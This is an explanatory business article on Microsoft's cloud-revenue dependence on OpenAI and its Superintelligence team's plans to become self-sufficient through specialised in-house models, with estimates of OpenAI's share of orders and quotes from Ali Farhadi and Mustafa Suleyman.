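OpenAI's share of the orders has probably fallen a little. Microsoft said that all the growth between March and June 2026 came from customers other than the leading AI laboratories. The total in June was $678 billion, up 84% in a year, or 25% without OpenAI. That puts the total a year earlier at about $368 billion. Even if none of that was OpenAI's, orders from everyone else would have grown to only about $461 billion, which leaves at least $217 billion, or roughly a third, for OpenAI.

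OpenAI seems to be paying Microsoft more, however, as it starts to use the computing it ordered. It paid about $10 billion from July to September, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), but this German article was written with AI assistance, so the figure needs confirmation. That would be 11% of Microsoft's revenue for the quarter. In the year to June, OpenAI and the other leading laboratories together accounted for only a little over a tenth of Microsoft's $214 billion in cloud revenue, or more than $21 billion.

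This kind of dependence is less dangerous while computing capacity is scarce. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in July that demand still exceeded supply and that the same infrastructure could run any customer's models. If OpenAI cut its orders in such a market, Microsoft could rent the machines to someone else. That would be much harder if OpenAI ran short of money because demand for AI had fallen everywhere.

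### How long will self-sufficiency take?

Ali Farhadi, who leads the Superintelligence team, describes self-sufficiency as a long-term mission, according to Foley. In his August interview with GeekWire, he said companies would next compete more on cost, reliability, specialisation and deploying models at scale than on building bigger models that win benchmarks.

Farhadi's priority is good models, both general and specialized. He thinks a specialized model is the better buy for much office work, because if it can match a larger one "at a fraction of a cost, it's just a no-brainer". Microsoft is developing one such model with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, using the clinic's medical data. When asked about AGI, Farhadi replied, "I don't understand what that means." Much of Microsoft's earlier contract with OpenAI had depended on AGI.

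Farhadi's approach could reduce Microsoft's dependence faster than trying to beat OpenAI at everything. Each narrow model takes over one kind of task, as MAI-Image-2 did in PowerPoint, so Microsoft doesn't have to wait for a model that can do all of them. But the hardest tasks, which need broad knowledge and long reasoning, will be the last to move from OpenAI and Anthropic, and customers may value those most.

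In an interview after the June launch, published as *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, Suleyman said Microsoft had to be able to be self-sufficient in the long term, which he defined as "over five, six, seven, 10 years". That is compatible with his target of leading models by 2027, because a company can build one excellent model well before it can run all its products without outside help. Counted from June 2026, his range runs from 2031 to 2036. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models ends in 2032, so if Microsoft takes longer than that to become self-sufficient, it would have to negotiate an extension or rely on another supplier.
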